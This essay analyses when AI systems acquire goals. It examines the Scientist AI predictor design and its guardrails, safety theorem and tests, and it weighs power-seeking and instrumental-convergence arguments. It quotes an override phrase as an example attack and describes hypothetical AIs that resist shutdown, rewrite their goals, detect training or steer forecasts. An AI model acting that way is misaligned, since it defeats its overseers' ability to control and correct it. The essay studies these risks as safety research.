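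Training a model to imitate human text can lead it to act as if it had goals, because the text reflects its writers' goals. If a prompt describes an employee who is about to lose a job, the model may plausibly continue with the employee trying to keep it. This can cause trouble even if the model has no goals of its own, because software may carry out what it writes. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* cites a finding by Anthropic that training on text about undesirable behaviour makes AIs more likely to behave that way.

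Reinforcement is a more direct route to goals because it makes some outputs more likely because of their effects. Bengio lists three kinds, which differ in whether the reward depends on those effects. An equation's answer is correct regardless of what it causes, so rewarding correct answers need not teach a model to change its surroundings, unless it can tamper with the checker. Rewarding a model for a repaired program or a completed purchase rewards a change in its surroundings. Rewarding approval rewards an effect on a person, and Bengio attributes flattery to this, since raters often give higher marks to what they want to hear.

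Bengio uses "seeks" as shorthand when he describes a model, much as people say that a plant seeks the light. Reinforcement leaves a model acting "as if it were pursuing whatever its training rewarded", and he finds this description useful for predicting what the model will do. He makes no claim about consciousness. His view is close to Dennett's intentional stance, and it doesn't solve the problem of Carlsmith's gold coins, where more than one goal fits the training. Drexler denies that reinforcement learning systems seek rewards at all, since the rewards only guide changes to the system. The two positions are compatible because Bengio claims only that the model behaves as if it sought rewards.

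A scaffold can supply a goal without any further training. Suppose a predictor estimates that three draft emails have a 10, 30 and 60 per cent chance of leading to a sale. Adding one line of code that sends the highest-scoring draft creates a system that pursues sales. If the third draft contains a lie, the system will still send it, even though the predictor's estimates were unbiased. People can find this goal by reading the code. The goal is harder to find if the scaffold prompts a model to say what an expert salesperson would do next, because it then comes from the expert whom the model imitates.

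Finally, training might produce an optimiser inside the network. Training scores only a network's outputs, so if two networks score equally well, it can't distinguish one that applies learned rules from one that searches internally for outputs that achieve a goal. For example, a forecaster might learn to search for whatever reduces its errors. While it is trained on records of past events, it can only do this by predicting better. Once people act on its forecasts, it could also reduce its errors by making the world easier to predict.

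### Forecasts that make themselves true

Suppose depositors read a predictor's forecasts about their bank. If the predictor publishes a low probability of a bank run, people leave their money in the bank and the chance of a run is 0.05. If it publishes a high probability, people rush to withdraw and the chance is 0.95. Forecasts of 0.05 and 0.95 would therefore both be accurate.

Bengio and colleagues express the requirement for an accurate forecast as

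q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q)).

- y is the event, here a bank run, and x is the background information.
- Q is the predictor's estimate.
- Q̃ is the forecast that people actually see.
- "do" means that somebody sets that forecast to q and leaves everything else alone.

The predictor should still agree with the number after accounting for the effect of publishing it. Both 0.05 and 0.95 meet this condition, and the usual logarithmic penalty has an expected value of 0.199 for each. Something other than accuracy therefore has to determine which number the predictor publishes, and that choice determines whether a run is likely.

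If the numbers are less symmetrical, a forecast that causes the disaster can score better for accuracy than one that prevents it. Suppose a high forecast makes a bank run 99 per cent likely. The expected penalty for an accurate forecast of 0.99 is only 0.056, because the outcome is nearly certain. A developer who rewarded the predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts would be training it to cause bank runs. LawZero gives the example of a footballer who predicts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then plays badly on purpose.

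Sometimes any forecast becomes wrong once it is published. Suppose drivers use a road if the published chance of a jam is below 0.5 and avoid it otherwise. Suppose also that the chance of a jam is 0.8 if they use the road and 0.1 if they avoid it. Bengio and colleagues would have the scaffold publish the number closest to the probability that results from publishing it. Here that is just under 0.5, which is a little over 0.3 too low.

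Where several forecasts are accurate, they would also leave the choice to the scaffold. One rule is to pick the forecast that makes harm least likely, which here is 0.05. Fornasiere and colleagues suggest a rule that ignores consequences, such as picking the least certain forecast. That rule can't choose between 0.05 and 0.95, which are equally far from even odds. If the choice were between 0.05 and 0.6, it would pick 0.6 and make a run much more likely. The rule that avoids harm therefore seems better. It is openly a preference, but it is written in code that people can inspect and dispute, rather than built into the predictor.

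### How the Scientist AI is meant to stay neutral

The Scientist AI design is meant to block each route before training starts. To guard against imitation, software sorts the training data into two categories. The first contains facts, such as direct measurements, the results of computations and proven statements. The second contains records that somebody said something, and most ordinary text goes here, with its source and date. For example, "Newton has an apple" becomes "Newton said 'I have an apple' in 1666", which is true whether or not he had one.

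The predictor must still learn about the world from these records. Whenever a record shows that someone asserted a claim, training therefore includes the truth of the claim as a hidden variable that could help to explain the assertion. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1 per cent, and a newspaper would print it 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 10 per cent of the time if it were false. If two newspapers print it independently, the probability rises to

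(0.01 × 0.8²) ÷ (0.01 × 0.8² + 0.99 × 0.1²) ≈ 0.39.

If the second newspaper always copies the first, its report adds nothing and the probability is only about 0.07. A thousand more copies would not change that probability, but a language model trained on them would mainly learn to write the claim.

This treatment should also weaken some attacks, because the text "ignore all previous instructions" enters the system as a record that someone wrote those words, not as an instruction to follow. For the same reason, Bengio and colleagues don't start from a pretrained language model, which has already learned to continue text as the person who wrote it would.

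To prevent reinforcement, they require that training never use the consequences of the predictor's answers. The training target is the set of probabilities that follow from a starting distribution and a fixed collection of data, and the predictor gets a perfect score only when it matches them. Nothing in the process may reward, penalise, rank or select a predictor because of what its answers cause or are likely to cause. The same rule covers choosing between saved versions, so developers may not keep the one whose forecasts worked out best after release. They can add what happened after release to the data for a later training run, but only as further evidence for the predictor to explain.

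A more formal version of the requirement uses symmetry. If two possible futures are equally probable at the outset and differ only by swapping labels, training should treat them alike. Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a counter that starts at zero on a number line and moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor publishes a probability between 0.25 and 0.75 that the next move will be to the right, that becomes the true probability, so a biased predictor could steer the counter. Swapping left and right changes nothing essential, so a predictor that forecasts 0.75 at position 3 must forecast 0.25 at position −3. A predictor steering the counter to 5 would have to forecast 0.75 at both positions, which the symmetry rules out.

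A system could still steer towards zero without breaking the symmetry, because pushing left at 3 and right at −3 is symmetrical. Bengio and colleagues note this, and say that the strength of the protection depends on how many such symmetries the real world has. They have not worked out how many apply to any realistic harm. For example, a bank run and a quiet day at the bank are not obviously mirror images.

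Counterfactual questions are a way to handle forecasts that affect the events they predict. During training, developers ask how probable a bank run would be if the published forecast were 0.05, then if it were 0.5, and so on, rather than simply asking whether there will be a run. Each question fixes the published forecast in advance, so the predictor doesn't choose it. According to Fornasiere and colleagues, getting accurate answers to such questions is still an open problem. One difficulty is that only one forecast is ever published, so nobody observes what the others would have caused. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases to the training data, in which forecasts affect outcomes and the results are known.

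A guardrail then decides whether to release each answer. It uses the predictor to compare the chance of a specified harm with and without the answer's release. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55 per cent chance that they would and a 30 per cent chance that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the scaffold returns "no prediction". The guardrail is designed to take consequences into account, but that rule is written into the scaffold rather than the predictor. The design also assumes that withholding an answer is safe, which may not hold. If a regulator publishes a forecast for a bank every Monday, skipping one week could start a run on the bank.

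### What the safety theorem proves

Even if the target is neutral, training might produce a network that only resembles it. Bengio and colleagues therefore ask how likely training is to produce a *dangerous* predictor. A predictor is dangerous if, even with its guardrail in place, it would raise the odds of a specified harm by more than a chosen limit, compared with never answering.

They sort possible predictors into bands by training score, so that those in a band are about equally far from the target. The theorem states that at every step of training

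P(dangerous) ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band when networks start with random settings. C is the largest factor by which training increases the share within a band. If R is one in a billion and C is 1,000, the chance of getting a dangerous predictor is at most one in a million. If R is 1 per cent and C is still 1,000, the limit is 10, which is uninformative because no probability exceeds 1.

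The share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C × R, so the average over all bands can't be higher. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as algebraic, assuming its main condition holds, which is that a suitable C exists. The case for safety therefore depends on whether C and R are small, and nobody has measured either.

Their argument that R is small starts from harms that require many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a predictor guards a mental-health chatbot, and serious harm to 100 users would require the predictor to miss the danger in 100 conversational turns with each user, or 10,000 mistakes in total. If one predictor in 100 made any given mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share of predictors making all of them would be 0.01 to the power of 10,000, or 1 in 10^20,000.

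However, one network's mistakes are rarely independent. A network that has learned to underestimate psychological harm may miss the danger in all 10,000 turns for the same reason, and the share of such networks could be close to 1 in 100. Bengio and colleagues say that the calculation is only illustrative and that the theorem doesn't assume independence. An appendix replaces the calculation with a geometrical argument that a predictor can deviate from the target in an enormous number of directions, few of which combine to support a particular harm. They acknowledge that this argument can fail if the training score barely penalises the harmful directions. This is the weakest point in the case, because a system that generalises can be expected to repeat the same error across many situations.

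The argument that C is small is more convincing. If no part of training responds to consequences, training can favour dangerous predictors only by accident, for instance because they resemble accurate ones in some other way. But this argument depends on developers following the rule, including when they choose which version to keep.

Safety also requires that the target itself be safe behind the guardrail. Bengio and colleagues list this as a separate assumption because many answers that each carry a little risk could together carry a lot. With that assumption, they also have a simpler result that doesn't need C to be small. Given enough computing power, a predictor that gets ever closer to the target ends up as safe as the target. The theorem is meant to cover the time before the predictor reaches that point.

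### Objections, omissions and experiments

Bengio and colleagues discuss a number of objections themselves. In several cases their reply leaves part of the problem open.

| Objection | Their reply | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Most human text consists of claims, so the predictor may never learn to state facts outside science | Training treats the truth of every recorded claim as a hidden variable | Whether this works in practice, which they treat as a premise to test |
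| Sorting contested claims requires a theory of truth | Everyone can agree that a person *made* a claim | No guarantee that the system finds moral truths |
| An optimiser could arise inside the network by accident | It could cause serious harm only through many coordinated errors, which few networks make | Whether such networks are rare enough |
| The network may know things that its answers don't reveal | It must explain its estimates through statements whose probabilities it also estimates | Knowledge that it cannot put into words |
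| Nobody can calculate the target probabilities exactly | The guardrail can use wider margins and withhold more answers | How large the errors will be |
| A competitive AI has to run experiments and use tools | The scaffold can do this, under rules that people inspect | Whether the resulting agent is safe |

The last reply matters most for Gwern's argument. A company could obey every rule for training the predictor and still build an agent around it, because customers want things done. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) states that the safety case does not cover larger agents built on the predictor, and that LawZero is now researching such agents. The case also excludes deliberate misuse and isolated honest mistakes. Bengio and colleagues add that they have not analysed interactions between several predictors, or data chosen to steer the system. Their guarantee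 is relative to what the data support, so even a perfect predictor would miss a hazard that the data don't reveal.

They report no experiments on a trained predictor, but they propose a way to test their claim that dangerous predictors are rare. Researchers could train many predictors from different random starting points, group them by training score and search each group for dangerous ones. Finding many in one group would refute the claim, while finding none would be much weaker evidence, since a search can miss them. The high-scoring groups, which are the ones that matter, would also be hard to sample because a network with random settings almost never scores well. Researchers could also retrain an existing language model on data that mark claims as claims, then compare its honesty and accuracy with the original's.

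### Signs that a system is no longer goal-free

Some signs that a system may be acquiring goals appear in the training records before they appear in its behaviour. For example, developers may start training on customers' ratings, or keep whichever version's forecasts came true most often. Either step selects a system for its effects, even if the training code contains no reward. A change to the scaffold can matter as much. The Scientist AI predictor keeps no memory between questions, which makes it harder to carry a plan from one answer to the next. Adding a memory would therefore be a reason to repeat every test.

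Cases with two accurate forecasts allow a more sensitive version of the earlier behavioural test with the collapsed bridge, because accuracy alone doesn't determine which forecast the predictor gives. A tester could invent 100 such cases, vary which outcome gives the predictor more computing power, and ask for a forecast without saying which one will be published. A neutral predictor may have habits, such as preferring low numbers, but these should be unrelated to computing power. If it chose the forecast that brought more computing power in 90 of the 100 cases, the result would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

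The direction of a system's errors may also show whether it has a goal. Suppose a guardrail misjudges harm 20 times and underestimates it every time. If each error were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance of this would be about one in a million. But one-sided errors can also come from poor data, as with the classifier whose developers doubled the weight on tumours. The tester should therefore check whether the errors would serve a common goal. Underestimating every kind of harm looks like a bias, while underestimating only the harms that would follow from giving the system more access looks more like a goal.

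A tester can also check whether the predictor has gone back to imitating people. It should distinguish "this drug is safe" from "the manufacturer says that this drug is safe". If its probabilities for such pairs converge on subjects where people often lie or exaggerate, it may be reporting what people say. Its estimates should also depend on the reasons it gives. If it gives a reason for thinking that a bridge is safe, and new evidence shows that the reason is false, its estimate that the bridge is safe should normally fall.

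Testing during training may not be enough, because a network might be able to detect training. In an experiment listed by LawZero, researchers disturbed the internal activity of language models while the models processed one sentence of a text. Models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. They could also learn from examples in the prompt to distinguish random noise from dropout, a common training technique that switches off parts of a network. This gives testers a reason to compare models' answers with and without such clues, although the experiment doesn't show that any model uses them to behave differently.

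| System | How it could acquire a goal, or a broader one | What to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | A manufacturer replaces it with a controller that learns from energy bills | Heating patterns that change how the residents behave |
| Classical chess engine | A developer trains a successor on whether its opponents resign | Moves chosen to intimidate people and not to win on the board |
| Twitching robot | Engineers reward it for the total number of twitches | Charging its battery before it twitches |
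| Pretrained language model | A prompt or scaffold gives it a role with a plan, or developers train it on outcomes | The same aim appearing under unrelated prompts |
| Scientist AI predictor | Developers select versions by the effects of their answers | Forecasts that depend on what the system would gain |
| Tool-using language model | Rewards for many tasks favour something useful in all of them | Gathering access or resources that the current task doesn't need |

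Ordinary business decisions may be a bigger danger for the Scientist AI predictor than a flaw in the mathematics. Suppose a company trains two equally accurate versions, offers each to half of its customers, and keeps the one that more of them pay to renew. The version it keeps may be slightly more reassuring or alarming than the evidence supports. If the company uses that version to help prepare the next pair and repeats the process every few months, the bias can grow with each release, even though every training run complied with the rules.

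## Matching the verdict to the arguments about danger

An argument about AI risk applies to a system only if the system meets the argument's premises. This is easy to check for Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking, which *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) sets out as six premises. The first is that people will be able to build powerful AI systems that are also agentic, so the argument clearly doesn't apply to a pure predictor. The premise about goals is harder to find in several better-known arguments.

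### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro wrote *The Basic AI Drives* to show that "sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design" will develop certain tendencies unless their designers counteract them. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A system that seeks goals has reason to model its own workings and improve itself.
2. As it improves itself, it will clarify its goals and represent them as a utility function.
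3. It will protect that function from modification, and protect whatever measures its success from corruption.
4. It will also protect itself from harm, acquire resources and use them efficiently.

In *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*, Shah points out that Omohundro starts by assuming goal-directed behaviour and derives utility maximisation from it. The argument therefore needs a system that has goals and is intelligent enough to see what would help it achieve them, but the system need not start out as a utility maximiser.

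Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, accepts the underlying idea but finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. Filing a tax return helps people avoid trouble that would interfere with most things they want, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it.

### Bostrom's two theses

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other, where each point is a possible agent. A predictor without goals can't be placed on this graph, so the thesis does not settle whether such a system could exist.

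Bostrom notes that the orthogonality thesis gets support from David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate an action without some desire. If Hume was right, a system could have any number of true beliefs and still want nothing. The thesis also doesn't imply that AI will cause harm, only that a very intelligent machine wouldn't automatically be wise or kind.

Bostrom's prediction of harmful behaviour comes from his instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would help an agent achieve almost any final goal, so he expects many intelligent agents to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, keeping its goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

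The argument that an agent will try to preserve itself assumes that its final goal extends some way into the future. If the agent still exists later, it can help achieve the goal, so it has a reason to keep existing. A system without goals has no such reason. Neither does a system that cares only about its next output, unless something threatens to stop it before it produces that output.

This reasoning doesn't require a maximiser, since someone who wants a comfortable retirement also has a reason to stay alive. But one of Bostrom's more alarming examples, a machine that has to make 32 paperclips, does require one. Suppose the machine has made them, is 99 per cent sure that they meet the specification, and can correct any fault it finds. Each further inspection removes nine-tenths of its remaining doubt, so the next raises its confidence by 0.9 percentage points, the one after that by 0.09,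 and so on. As long as inspections don't reduce its utility, an expected utility maximiser will keep inspecting and gathering resources for more inspections. A machine with the same goal that stops at 99 per cent won't inspect further or take more resources.

Philosophers disagree about whether agents would try to keep their goals, but both sides assume that the system has a goal. Bostrom himself lists exceptions to goal preservation, such as an agent that changes its goals so that others will trust it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe a paperclip maximiser whose programmers are thinking of switching it off. It rewrites its utility function to give their wishes as much weight as paperclips, because it expects to make more paperclips that way than if it were switched off. Southan, Ward and Semler, in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental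 Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

### How the definition of a goal changes the odds

Suppose a system can either shut down or stay on and then water the plants, sort the post or sweep the floor. We know nothing about what it wants, so we give each of the four outcomes a random utility drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each outcome is equally likely to have the highest utility, and three of the four require staying on, so staying on is best in three cases out of four.

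Now suppose we instead give random utilities to the two first actions, "shut down" and "stay on". With only two utilities to compare, staying on is best half the time. The system has the same options as before, but the odds have changed because we attached the utilities to something else.

The higher figure also depends on the system being able to choose among the three chores. If the chore is picked at random, the expected utility of staying on is the average of three random utilities. That average is as likely to be above the utility of shutting down as below it, so the odds are even again.

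Thorstad shows that the result also depends on how we divide up the outcomes. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a set of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between freely but never leave. If Dreamland has nine states, there are twelve outcomes, and a chore is best in only three of the twelve cases.

| What gets the random utilities | What decides the final outcome | Chance that staying on is best |
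|---|---|---|
| Shutdown and three chores | The system's choice | 3 in 4 |
| Shutdown and three chores | Dice choose the chore | 1 in 2 |
| The two first actions | Makes no difference | 1 in 2 |
| Nine Dreamland states and three chores | The system's choice | 1 in 4 |

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, prove a more general version of the first row. They consider artificial environments with a finite number of states, each with a reward. If the environment has a shutdown state and at least one other state where the agent can remain, then for at least half of the ways of assigning any given set of rewards to the states, a policy that earns the highest average reward in the long run will avoid shutdown.

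In the example, if the rewards are 10, 3, 2 and 1, there are 24 ways to assign them to the four outcomes. Shutdown gets the 10 in six of these, and the other 18, or three-quarters, favour staying on. The same is true for any four different numbers. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) proves that the share is at least three-quarters for a small environment with one shutdown state and three alternatives. The tendency can be much stronger when there are many more alternatives. The paper suggests that perhaps only one in a million reward functions would make it best for Pac-Man to die immediately.

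Turner and his co-authors call this seeking power, and they define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They measure a state's power by how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions. If rewards are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a shutdown state has a power of 1/2, while a state from which a patient agent can settle in either of two places has a power of about 2/3.

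The theorems require that rewards attach to states of the world and that the agent care about more than the next step. Both conditions also matter in the example. Turner and colleagues note that if rewards are random and only the next state counts, two actions that lead to different states are equally likely to be best. The same is true when the utilities belong to the first actions. Shah's utility function for the twitching robot also scores actions, so the fact that it fits gives us no reason to expect the robot to resist shutdown.

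Strict maximisation is less important. In the example, a system that picked at random between its two best outcomes would still shut down only a quarter of the time on average. *The Veto Variable* (2026) explains that Turner and Tadepalli extended the result to a broad class of decision-makers that people can redirect from one goal to another, and that Krakovna and Kramar extended it to goals an agent learns in training. The paper treats as an open question whether today's trained systems represent shutdown as a disadvantage, and notes that Turner has argued that trained policies do not optimise reward.

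### Gallow's critique and the replies

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, considers a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires we draw at random from all possible desires. He thinks it is fair to ask why Sia needs desires at all, since she might play chess or direct air traffic without wanting anything, but he grants for the sake of argument that she has some.

Gallow proves that in a single choice between two options with different expected consequences, random desires are equally likely to favour either one, even if one would bring Sia great wealth. When there are three or more options, those that leave less to chance have a slight advantage. An uncertain option is less likely to have the highest value, because its value is an average over many possible worlds and averages are less often extreme. In one of Gallow's illustrations, the chances that Sia's desires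 favour each of three options are 38, 33 and 29 per cent. He doubts that this bias favours self-improvement, because Sia can't easily predict what a more intelligent version of herself would do.

Gallow partly agrees with Turner about sequential choices. Other things being equal, Sia will favour an early choice that leaves her more choices later, as in the chores example. She will also tend to preserve her desires. Suppose she can either keep them and then choose between two prizes, or change them in a way that makes her take the first prize. Keeping them lets her choose between two possible worlds, while changing them leads to only one. If each of these three worlds is equally likely to be the one she likes best, she will keep her desires two times out of three.

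However, an agent that prefers having more choices may still risk its own survival. Gallow describes a game in which Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game with her alive, or play Russian roulette, which has a one-in-six chance of killing her. If she survives, she gets the same offer again. Playing opens up many more possible courses of action than the safe option, so randomly chosen desires will often favour it. A world without humans might also offer Sia fewer choices, because other agents tend to create choices for her. Gallow concludes that Bostrom's thesis contains some truth but at best weakly supports the view that catastrophe is the default outcome.

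An obvious objection is that nobody will draw an AI's goals at random. In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow says that this is the place to object, and asks his critics which probabilities they would use instead. Developers reward systems for things like profits and finished tasks, which money and computing power often help to achieve, so realistic goals may favour gathering resources more than random ones do. But developers also try to reward good behaviour, as Turner and his co-authors acknowledge, so realistic goals might include more reasons for restraint too.

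Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss Gallow's results and say the exact force of convergence arguments is still under investigation. They also point out that states seek power without necessarily destroying all their competitors. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney 2025) finds some truth in the claim that power is useful for most goals, but suggests that the claim may be of limited use for prediction because there isn't always a way to rank an agent's options.

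### From avoiding shutdown to taking power

Even if a system would avoid shutdown, it might do so without harming anyone. Thorstad separates three claims that people often run together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- Many intelligent agents will pursue power.
- They will pursue it to a degree that, if they succeeded, would permanently disempower humanity.

Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but that he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The third claim therefore needs a premise that the agent cares little about everything that stands in its way.

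He argues that the power-seeking theorems don't provide this premise. An agent that wants to save whales will try to put itself in a good position to save whales, which counts as seeking power in Turner's sense. Turner and his co-authors conjecture that optimal policies will accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they say they don't yet formally understand when this would disempower anyone.

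Thorstad also objects to inferring an agent's behaviour from shuffled rewards. If an agent values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less, it will shut itself down, even though most ways of shuffling its values would make it stay on. To predict what trained systems will do, we need to know which values training is likely to produce, and we can't learn that by counting every shuffle equally.

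Dreamland shows the same difficulty more clearly. If counting outcomes is a good guide to behaviour, developers could keep AI systems harmless by giving them a large enough Dreamland. But if a sensible agent would see all the Dreamland states as much the same, we can't infer much from shutdown being only one state either. This is a strong objection to counting, but it doesn't affect Bostrom's simpler argument that an agent usually can't work towards a future goal while it is switched off.

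A system therefore resists shutdown only if it has a goal that staying on would help it achieve and knows enough to recognise the threat. Even then, it may not resist, because in theory an agent with Thornley's preferential gaps would give up nothing to prevent a shutdown.

### A slightly wrong utility function

Another common argument is that a superintelligent system will maximise some utility function, and that the result could be catastrophic if the function is even slightly wrong. Shah replies that some slight errors are harmless. Suppose a utility function gives 1 to good histories of the world and 0 to bad ones, but mistakenly gives 1 to a history in which Shah needlessly stubs his toe. At worst, a perfect maximiser of this function would let him stub his toe.

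The danger comes from a system pursuing a goal that is wrong about something important. Thorstad quotes an example from Russell's *Human Compatible*, in which people ask a machine to cure cancer as quickly as possible and it gives everyone on Earth tumours to test treatments. Suppose this plan would find a cure in 35 months and a harmless plan would take 36. A system that maximises speed alone will choose the tumours to save a month. A system that takes the first plan it finds under 40 months might choose either. So this argument depends on the system having a goal and coming close to maximising it.

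Thorstad doubts that an advanced system would misunderstand its instructions so badly. When he asked GPT-4o, by then an old model, to suppose that its sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to consider infecting people. This shows that the model could recognise the objection to infecting people, but it is weaker evidence about what a trained agent would do when a harmful shortcut earned it a reward, since a system can understand a rule and still break it.

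None of these arguments applies to a system merely because it is intelligent:

| Argument | What it requires in the way of goals | Whether it requires maximisation |
|---|---|---|
| Omohundro's drives | A goal, which he includes in the definition of AI | No, he derives it |
| Orthogonality thesis | Concerns only agents that have final goals | No |
| Instrumental convergence | A goal that extends into the future | Only in extreme cases, such as endless inspections |
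| Slightly wrong utility function | A goal that is wrong about something important | Yes, or something close to it |
| Resistance to shutdown | A goal that staying on would serve | No |

### Dangers that need no goals

An AI without goals can still be dangerous when a person supplies the goal. A system that predicts which of ten recipes would produce a deadly toxin is as useful to a poisoner as to a safety inspector. This danger grows with the breadth of the system's knowledge, so the reasoning-based definitions of intelligence are a better guide to it than any test for goals.

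A predictor can also do harm through errors that serve no purpose. If it assigns each of 10,000 medical answers a 99 per cent chance of being right, and those probabilities are accurate, about 100 of the answers will still be wrong. Doctors may act on all of those wrong answers.

A system without goals can also become part of a larger agent. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong imagines a supercomputer outside the universe that calculates the future, paired with an obedient agent inside the universe that has a measurable goal and takes the computer's advice. He calls the pair an "ultimate agent", although the supercomputer only calculates. The arguments about goals would then apply to the pair. A commenter on *Contra "Strong Coherence"* makes a similar point about real systems, saying that people can always put a mind inside a loop that evaluates plans, even if this is inefficient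 and usually a bad idea.

Finally, a system may fail in no consistent direction, as models did on the harder questions in the "hot mess" experiments. Suppose a controller at a chemical plant opens the wrong valve at random in 1 case out of 100. The resulting explosion is as serious as an intended one, but random failures have different remedies from wrong goals. If three such controllers make independent mistakes and the plant follows the majority, it will open the wrong valve only about 3 times in 10,000. Majority voting would not help if all three controllers shared a wrong goal, because they would agree on the wrong action.

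### Verdicts on the six systems

The verdicts below are for each system on its own, unless the table mentions something else.

| System | Intelligent by goal achievement | Intelligent by versatile reasoning | Goal-directed by measurement | Arguments that apply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Very little | No | Borderline | None about goals; it can malfunction |
| Classical chess engine | Only at chess | No | Yes, within the game | None about taking power or resisting shutdown; people can use it to cheat |
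| Twitching robot | Very little | No | No | None about goals; it can hit someone |
| Pretrained language model | Considerably, with a suitable prompt | A serious candidate | Disputed | Misuse, error, inconsistency and use in a larger agent |
| Scientist AI predictor | No score alone; potentially high with a decision rule | Yes, if it works as intended | No, if it works as intended | Misuse, error and use in a larger agent |
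| Tool-using language model | The most of the six | Yes | Yes, at least during a task | All the dangers without goals; those with goals to the extent that its goals last and reach beyond the task |

People dispute whether a pretrained language model is goal-directed, partly because they disagree about what a desire is. Cappelen and colleagues cite an argument by Cappelen and Dever that current language models are full agents with beliefs, desires and intentions, while Bengio's group classes pretrained models as not goal-directed. The desires expressed in a model's text may belong only to the character it is playing, as with the politicians that Llama imitated.

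For safety, whether a goal belongs to the model or to a character it plays mainly affects how long the danger lasts. If the model writes a survival plan for a character and a scaffold carries it out, arguments about resisting shutdown apply to that run in either case. But if the model itself has no such goal, the danger should end when the prompt is removed.

The entry for the tool-using model leaves open how long its goals last. *Contra "Strong Coherence"* (strong coherence means having one fixed utility function) argues that trained systems, like animals, probably have values that influence particular decisions instead of a single ultimate goal. If so, instrumental convergence might look very different from what Bostrom described.

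The essay's own evidence suggests one way this could still be dangerous. Fear, play and friendship helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, but people now value some of these things for their own sake. Similarly, if access to more computers helped a model finish thousands of different training tasks, the model might come to seek access out of habit, even when it had no use for it, without first reasoning that access would serve an ultimate goal.

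The Scientist AI's entry under goal achievement depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone added a decision rule, the combined system would be goal-directed and the arguments about goals could apply to it, so the table would need a seventh row for it.

### Two errors about goals

It is a mistake to define AI as goal-directed and then conclude that all AI is dangerous. Omohundro's paper comes close to this when it defines an AI as something with goals, then argues that AI systems of any design must be built carefully to prevent harm. The argument is consistent as long as "AI" keeps that meaning. But most readers also use the word for language models and other systems, whether or not anyone has checked that they have goals. If we replace "AI" with "goal-seeking system" throughout, the conclusion covers a pretrained language model only if someone shows that the model seeks goals.

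Armstrong builds the same assumption into his definition of AI, but he states it openly in a footnote: "We need to assume it has goals, of course." He also draws a more modest conclusion, that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. He informally counts a system as having a goal if it achieves similar outcomes from very different starting positions. A thermostat qualifies because it brings a room to 20 degrees from either 10 or 15, so a system with a goal in this sense may be no threat to anyone.

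The opposite mistake is to conclude that a system is safe because it is called a tool. Karnofsky's 2012 case for tools encourages this inference by generalizing from the harmlessness of Google Maps to general AI. But "tool" describes how people intend to use a program, not how developers trained it or what its users will connect it to.

Even a route finder that never deceives anyone can show a burglar the quickest way out of town. It can also become part of an agent without any change to its code. If engineers connect it to a self-driving car, the combined system will try to reach a destination and look for another route when a road is closed. If the map doesn't show that a bridge has collapsed, the car may try to cross it.
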